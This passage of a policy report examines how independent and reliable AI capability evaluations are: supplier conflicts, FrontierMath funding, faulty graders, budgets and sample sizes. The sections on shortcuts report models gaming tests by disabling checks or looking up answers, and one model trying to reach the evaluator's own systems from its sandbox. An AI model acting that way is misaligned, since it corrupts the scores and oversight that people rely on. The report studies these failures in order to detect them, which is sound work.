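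Congress is considering wider rules. The proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require large developers to be assessed every six months by an evaluator licensed through the Commerce Department. A separate discussion draft would make CAISI the main licensing body. CAISI would then have to decide which private evaluators count as independent, while some of its own tests come from OpenAI and outside contractors.

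Kalkar and colleagues, some of whom work for evaluation organisations, warn that lawmakers are acting before anyone has worked out the details. They want to separate choosing an evaluator from paying for the evaluation. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a central body that would accredit and fund evaluators, because labs now choose their own. Either plan would bring AI evaluation closer to the Gujarat system.

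### Whether the rules reach suppliers

All these rules cover the organisation that carries out an evaluation or signs the report, but few also cover a firm that only built the tests.

| Rule or proposal | Whom it covers | Effect on a tooling supplier |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | The evaluator and its staff | Indirect, through the general duty to disclose conflicts |
| The Forum's letter | Evaluators embedded in labs | None, unless the supplier is also the evaluator |
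| EU code of practice | Outside evaluators that labs use | None, unless the supplier is also the evaluator |
| California's SB 813 | Organisations seeking designation | Possible, if "documented methods" must include who built the tests |
| AVERI's levels | Auditors of labs | Indirect at most |
| RUSI's framework | Private testers with access to a model | Security controls if the supplier has access, but no rule on its income |

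Whether independence rules apply to a firm like Irregular depends on its role. RUSI's paper lists Irregular, METR, Apollo Research and AVERI as examples of outside evaluators. When Irregular tests a model for OpenAI's system card, the EU code's definition and the Forum's ban on other significant business are both relevant, and it would probably fail the Forum's test. When the same engineers write tasks for AISI, neither rule applies, though their work affects the score in both cases.

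Government evaluators are also largely outside these rules. RUSI deliberately left government regulators out of its study, the EU code covers evaluators that labs use, and SB 813 is a scheme for organisations that apply to the state of California. AISI or CAISI could adopt AEF-1 voluntarily.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) is a better starting point for the supplier problem. It was written about joint tests between countries with very unequal money and computing power, and it treats independence as a feature of the whole arrangement. Its questions include who defines the harms, tasks and scoring, who controls the computers and access to the model, and whether a participant could repeat the test and publish the result alone. AISI does fairly well on the last two points because it runs the tests on its own systems and software, though it needs labs' consent for early access. On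 the first point, Pattern Labs would have to be counted among those who define the harms, tasks and scoring for the suite that DSIT ordered in September 2024.

A licensing authority could also require the record of each evaluation to name the maker of each test. Kalkar and colleagues propose that this record state the version of the system, its intended uses, the data that affect its results and anything the evaluator left out. All of these items describe the product or the limits of the review, but the list is not meant to be complete.

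### AEF-1 applied to a state evaluator

Suppose a publicly funded state evaluator tests Lab A's new model on 100 hacking tasks of equal weight. The evaluator's staff wrote 60 of the tasks. A security firm wrote the other 40 and supplied the graders and human baselines for them. The firm gets 30 per cent of its income from Lab A, and Lab B, a competitor, owns 5 per cent of its shares. One of the engineers who wrote the tasks has a job offer from Lab A.

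The state evaluator passes section 2.2 because Lab A has no control over a government body. The evaluator has no shareholders, so it has no stake held by a competitor to disclose. Lab B's shares are in the supplier, not the evaluator. None of the officials running the test works for a lab, so the answer to the employment question is "no". Counting the engineer as evaluation staff would not change that answer, because she has only been offered a job.

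The evaluator could therefore complete these parts of the checklist honestly without mentioning the firm. Only the general duty to disclose potential conflicts might require the evaluator to mention it, and only if the evaluator decided that a supplier's income was relevant to its test.

It would be relevant here because the firm's tasks make up 40 per cent of the score. If lenient grading by the firm raised the model's success rate on those tasks by 10 percentage points, the total score would rise by 4 points, more than the 2.8 points that separated the two best models in AISI's April results.

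METR's test leads to the same answer. A reasonable outsider who learned that a firm with 30 per cent of its income from Lab A had written two-fifths of the test would probably trust the result less, at least until someone explained how the evaluator had checked the tasks. A useful disclosure would include:

- which tasks, graders and baselines the firm built, and their share of the total score
- how much of the firm's income came from Lab A and its competitors in the past four years
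- any shares that labs hold in the firm
- recent jobs at labs, and current job offers, among the people who wrote the tasks
- whether the firm has sold the same tasks or close copies to any lab.

The evaluator can disclose only what it knows, and the firm that builds the tests may have promised the labs confidentiality. The evaluator's contract would have to require the firm to disclose its ties to the labs and to update that disclosure for as long as the tests are in use. If the contract ended when the firm delivered the tests, the firm would not have to report that a lab offered one of its engineers a job a year later. To protect the firm's commercial secrets, the evaluator could publish the share of the firm's income that comes from labs in broad bands, such as 10 to 30 per cent.

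Some of these answers could also change who does the work. If the firm had sold Lab A close copies of the tasks, the evaluator would do better to replace the tasks than to add a warning to its report.

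## How a public evaluator can check a test suite it bought

A supplier can disclose every tie it has to a lab and still deliver bad tests. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) examined ten open-source test suites for AI agents. Seven had flawed tasks, seven had unreliable ways of judging success, and eight had unacknowledged design weaknesses. These faults survived even though anyone could inspect the suites, and far fewer people can inspect a private one.

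An evaluator that buys a test suite has to check it for four faults. A lab's model may have been trained on the tasks, the grader may accept a shortcut or reject a correct answer, the tasks may leave out what real attackers do, and the budget may be too small for a capable model to finish.

### FrontierMath, a test that OpenAI paid for

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard maths problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Epoch AI kept nearly all of them private so that models could not learn the answers. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model, which it said had solved 25 per cent of the problems. The same day, Epoch AI published a new version of its paper, in which it thanked OpenAI for its support. A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, pointed out that earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI and that many of the mathematicians who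 wrote the problems had not known of its role.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI also had the solutions, except for a planned set of 50 problems for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch AI could test any lab's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch AI had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement.

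OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. An Epoch AI employee who replied to the forum post admitted that the organisation should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. The employee also cited the held-out set as a safeguard, but Epoch AI's lead mathematician wrote that the set was still in development and that Epoch AI had not yet verified OpenAI's score.

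Several commenters noticed that a promise not to train on the test problems would not be enough. A lab that has the problems can try them on dozens of experimental models and keep the design that scores best, which tunes its models to the test without training on any solutions.

Epoch AI has since compared how well OpenAI's models do on problems whose solutions OpenAI has and on problems whose solutions it doesn't have. The figures come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tier 4 contains the hardest, research-level problems.

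| Model | Problems | Solved, OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

OpenAI's models did much worse on the Tier 4 problems OpenAI had than on the held-out ones, although they should have done better if access had helped. Epoch AI also saw no evidence of over-fitting. But the held-out Tier 4 problems may be easier, which could hide a real advantage from access. Epoch AI could separate the effect of access from the difference in difficulty by calculating the same gap for models from labs that never had the problems.

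Errors in the problems affected the scores more visibly than OpenAI's access did. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems, but in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The new version of 12 June corrected 135 problems and dropped 12, together 42 per cent of the set (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the changes). Scores rose across the board, and the ranking of models stayed similar (Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The errors had mostly made models look weaker than they were.

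Evaluators paid by AI labs have not always reported flattering scores. In July 2025 xAI paid Epoch AI to test its Grok 4 model, and Epoch AI published a score of 2 per cent on Tier 4, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Network faults interrupted eight of the 48 problems, so the true score may have been somewhat higher.

### Shortcuts and faulty graders

Hamin and Edelman of CAISI say that a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it is built. CAISI searched its old test logs for such cases, using the method in its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). It gave several language models the log of each run, the intended solution and a list of known tricks. Each model rated its confidence that cheating had occurred from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted cases with an average rating of at least 5. Staff then checked the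 successful cases by hand.

| Suite | What the tested models did | Logs with a successful cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found the flag or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up later code in which someone had fixed the fault | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled a check, or wrote code that suited only the grader's tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Crashed the server without using the intended weakness | 4.8% |

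These rates are minimums, because the search may have missed cases. The CVE-Bench figure is the most useful to a buyer because CAISI found that several models had exploited the same few of its 15 tasks, which suggests that those tasks are faulty. Failed attempts were much more common. On Cybench, all 14 models tried to guess a flag at least once, and none succeeded.

It isn't always clear what counts as a shortcut. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one FrontierMath problem after apparently finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about. A mathematician who did that would deserve credit, but the problem no longer required most of the work its author had intended.

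AISI ran a similar search in July 2026. All five models it examined had tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 per cent of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Asking the models afterwards was little help, because they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. AISI says its staff review the logs by hand for every capability result it publishes, and that to the best of its knowledge no published score includes a successful cheat. A configuration error made one of its tasks impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. AISI has since added checks that each task has a working solution.

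CAISI now runs coding tests offline. In hacking tests, it lets models install software but visit only approved sites. Its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* also suggests extra scoring checks hidden from the model and clearer rules in the prompt. CAISI's old CVE-Bench prompt forbade models from looking up any further information, although a human researcher would normally download the program's source code.

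The reviewing models became noticeably more reliable once CAISI gave them the intended solutions, so a buyer should require the supplier to provide them. DSIT did so for its company-network ranges, according to Contracts Finder's *Cyber Range Scenarios for Enterprise Networks* (2025).

Graders can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends abandoning a suite that OpenAI had built, partly because of contamination. OpenAI audited the 27.6 per cent of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of these, or about 16 per cent of the whole suite, had tests that reject correct solutions. If those tests rejected every correct solution, correct solutions alone could not earn a model more than 84 per cent. Mythos Preview scored 89.6 per cent in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, so either the faulty tests accepted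 some correct solutions or the model had learned what those tests require.

### Tasks that miss the threat

A suite with no leaks and perfect graders can still measure the wrong thing. Ghanem gave the example of cyber ranges that software generates by combining weaknesses from a list. These ranges tend to lack the clues that connect one part of a real network to another, such as a document on one machine that describes the layout of the rest. Ghanem also wanted tests to check whether the model had caused a real effect, for instance by copying data out of the network or changing how a simulated industrial controller behaves.

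To find such gaps, an evaluator needs people who deal with real intrusions to compare the tasks with what attackers do. These people should not work for the supplier, which would otherwise be judging its own test plan. The National Cyber Security Centre would be an obvious choice for AISI.

### Budgets set too low

In March 2026 AISI and Irregular published a joint study of how much a model's score depends on the amount of work it is allowed to do. Each ran part of its own private test suite with far higher limits than usual, on models released by the end of November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both found that success rates kept rising as the limits rose, and that newer models made better use of the extra tokens or turns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that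 models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rates AISI measured by roughly the same amount. AISI wrote that a model with 5 per cent success at 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent at 50 million, which is 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or 5 to 6 points per doubling.

Cost is a weak reason to set a low token limit. At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. If that average held for all 95 of its capture-the-flag tasks, five attempts at each would cost under $5,000 per model. Runs on large cyber ranges or with the newest models may cost much more.

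Irregular proposed choosing the budget for each attempt by its cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose the evaluator makes 20 attempts at $5 each and one succeeds, so the cost per success is $100. If it allows $10 each and four succeed, the cost per success falls to $50. At $40 each, with five successes, it rises to $160, because most of the extra money is spent on attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest cost per success indicates what an attack might cost a criminal, but a well-funded attacker could keep spending, so the evaluator should also test larger budgets.

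A later AISI study, *More compute, more capability*, shows how much the token limit can change a result. It puts the time horizon of the best models at roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year was also about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. On a set of health questions, though, every model stopped improving within its usual limit.

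Epoch AI had a similar problem with FrontierMath and raised its token limit tenfold in November 2025, after more and more models had run out of tokens. Earlier, the released o3 had scored 10 per cent in Epoch AI's own test, compared with 25 per cent in OpenAI's. Epoch AI thought OpenAI might have used more computing power, better supporting software or a different selection of problems.

AISI now tests the leading models at several budgets. It is also trying to define a minimum informative budget, the point beyond which raising the budget no longer lets models complete harder tasks.

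### How many tasks a comparison needs

An evaluator that suspects a leak can compare a model's results on the supplier's tasks with those on secret tasks that the evaluator's own staff wrote. In an illustrative example, each set has 40 tasks, the model attempts each task once, and its true success rate is about 70 per cent on both.

Luck will make the two measured rates differ. The standard error, which is the typical size of that chance difference, is

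SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂],

where p is the success rate on a set and n the number of tasks in it. Here it is √(0.21/40 + 0.21/40) = 0.102, or about 10 percentage points.

By the usual 5 per cent standard, a measured gap has to reach 1.96 standard errors, or 20 points, before the evaluator can rule out luck. But if the true gap were exactly 20 points, the measured gap would fall below 20 half the time. To detect a real gap 80 per cent of the time (a test's "power"), the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors larger. The smallest gap the evaluator can reliably detect is therefore (1.96 + 0.84) × 10.2, or about 29 points.

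The same reasoning gives the number of tasks needed in each set to find a gap of size d:

n = 2p(1 − p) × (2.8/d)².

To detect a gap of 10 points, n is 0.42 × 28², or about 330 tasks in each set. AISI would need about 660 tasks in total, seven times as many as it had in April. Detecting a gap of 5 points would require four times as many tasks. The FrontierMath comparison also has too few problems. With 237 in one set and 53 in the other, the standard error is 7.5 points, so the 10-point gap for GPT-5.4 Pro could easily be due to chance.

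*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a fuller version of the sample-size formula and recommends that evaluators also account for related tasks. Ten tasks that share a server and the same kind of flaw provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

Running each task many times removes only part of the uncertainty. CAISI distinguishes a model's accuracy on the tasks in a suite from its accuracy on the much larger set of similar tasks. Repeated runs improve the first estimate, but they can't show whether the evaluator's 40 tasks happened to be harder than the supplier's 40. Suppose two-thirds of the variance in the example comes from differences in difficulty between tasks and one-third from luck within a task. Ten runs of each task would cut the smallest reliable gap from 29 points to 24, and even a thousand runs would leave it above 23.

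Running each task several times helps more if the evaluator tests two models on both sets. It can then check whether the model from the supplier's customer leads a rival by more on the supplier's tasks than on the secret ones. If every task were equally hard for both models, the differences in difficulty between tasks would cancel out, and with ten runs per task the evaluator could reliably detect an extra lead of about 7 points. Real models have different strengths, so the smallest extra lead it could reliably detect would be larger. An extra lead could also arise without any wrongdoing, if the customer's model happened to be good at the kind of task the supplier tends to write.

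Even 40 secret tasks can catch a serious leak, because a model that has memorised the solutions might solve nearly all of the supplier's tasks but only half of the secret ones.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Fault it addresses | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive ownership, with a ban on resale | A lab buys the same tasks | New tasks in the same style | A higher price |
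| Ban on logged trial runs | Leaks before delivery | Leaks during the evaluator's own tests | Less testing by the supplier |
| Second supplier | One firm's errors and habits | Errors that both firms make | Another contract |
| Secret in-house tasks | Large leaks; lenient tasks | Small gaps | Staff time |
| Published list of suppliers | Hidden conflicts of interest | Faults in the tasks | Very little |
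| Building everything in-house | A supplier's conflicts of interest | The staff's own errors | Scarce experts and delay |

OpenAI owned the FrontierMath problems, so Epoch AI could not give them to another examiner without OpenAI's permission. A government that owns its tasks can pass them to a second examiner and bar the firm from selling them to a lab. The firm will charge more, since it can sell the work only once. The contract should also cover close copies and any older material the firm adapted, which the standard government form treats separately. Even with these terms, the firm's engineers will still know how they designed the tasks.

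DSIT's range contracts already ban trial runs on any model with logging. But this stops the supplier from trying its tasks on the strongest models if the labs host them and keep logs. Strong models are good at finding loopholes, so AISI would have to run that trial itself before accepting the work.

The ban also stops protecting a task once AISI tests a model on a lab's servers. To keep FrontierMath from DeepSeek, Epoch AI ran one of DeepSeek's models through another hosting company. Epoch tested a different system blind, entering the problems and collecting the answers itself without showing either to the developers. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that this system solved 23 of 48 Tier 4 problems. Such a blind test depends on the developers not looking at their own records.

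A second supplier would be most useful if it built the same kind of tasks, so that AISI could compare the two firms' work directly. Its tasks could also expose a faulty grader, which a Gujarat-style back-check would miss. But duplicating a set of ranges would be expensive, since DSIT paid about £590,000 and £1 million for its two sets. The two firms may also make the same mistakes if they rate difficulty with the same method or recruit from the same hacking competitions.

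Before o3 came out, a published list of suppliers would have let FrontierMath's contributors decide whether to take part and readers decide how far to trust OpenAI's score, although such a list would not improve the tasks themselves.

A public evaluator should start with the cheap measures, which are to secure exclusive rights, obtain the solutions, and publish names and budgets. It should then review the logs thoroughly, since this finds faults no matter who built the task. A secret set of about 40 tasks is also worth having, as long as nobody takes a clean result to rule out a small leak.

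### Why a government might still buy

AISI could probably afford to build more tests itself, since the ten contracts together came to about a seventh of one year's budget. It has more trouble finding people than money. Ghanem ended a description of how AISI builds ranges by asking anyone in the audience who had done such work to come and talk afterwards.

Buying can also be fast. DSIT chose the supplier of its company-network ranges in January 2025, and the contract ran for only seven weeks. A new government team would almost certainly have needed longer than that to recruit its first engineers. Speed mattered because models were improving so quickly that a test delivered late might already have been too easy. Irregular saw models' success rate on its hard tasks rise from almost zero to about 60 per cent.

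Firms that work with labs also learn things a government needs to know. In the March study, Irregular contributed a second private suite, and its results agreed with AISI's. That is better evidence than either suite alone, but the two may not have been fully separate, because AISI had built some of its advanced tasks with Irregular. Irregular also had some commercial interest in a high result, so AISI's own runs are the main reason to believe the finding.

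Outside experts can also contribute private tests. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme in which they supply datasets that model developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. In return, NIST tests leading models on the data and gives the contributors the results. This could bring in specialists who wouldn't bid for a contract, but NIST would still need to ask whether they also work for a lab.

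AISI also doesn't have to buy a whole suite from one source. It could buy the ranges, which require rare skills to build, and write more of the graders and time more of the human experts itself. Those parts need fewer specialists, and much of a score's meaning depends on them.
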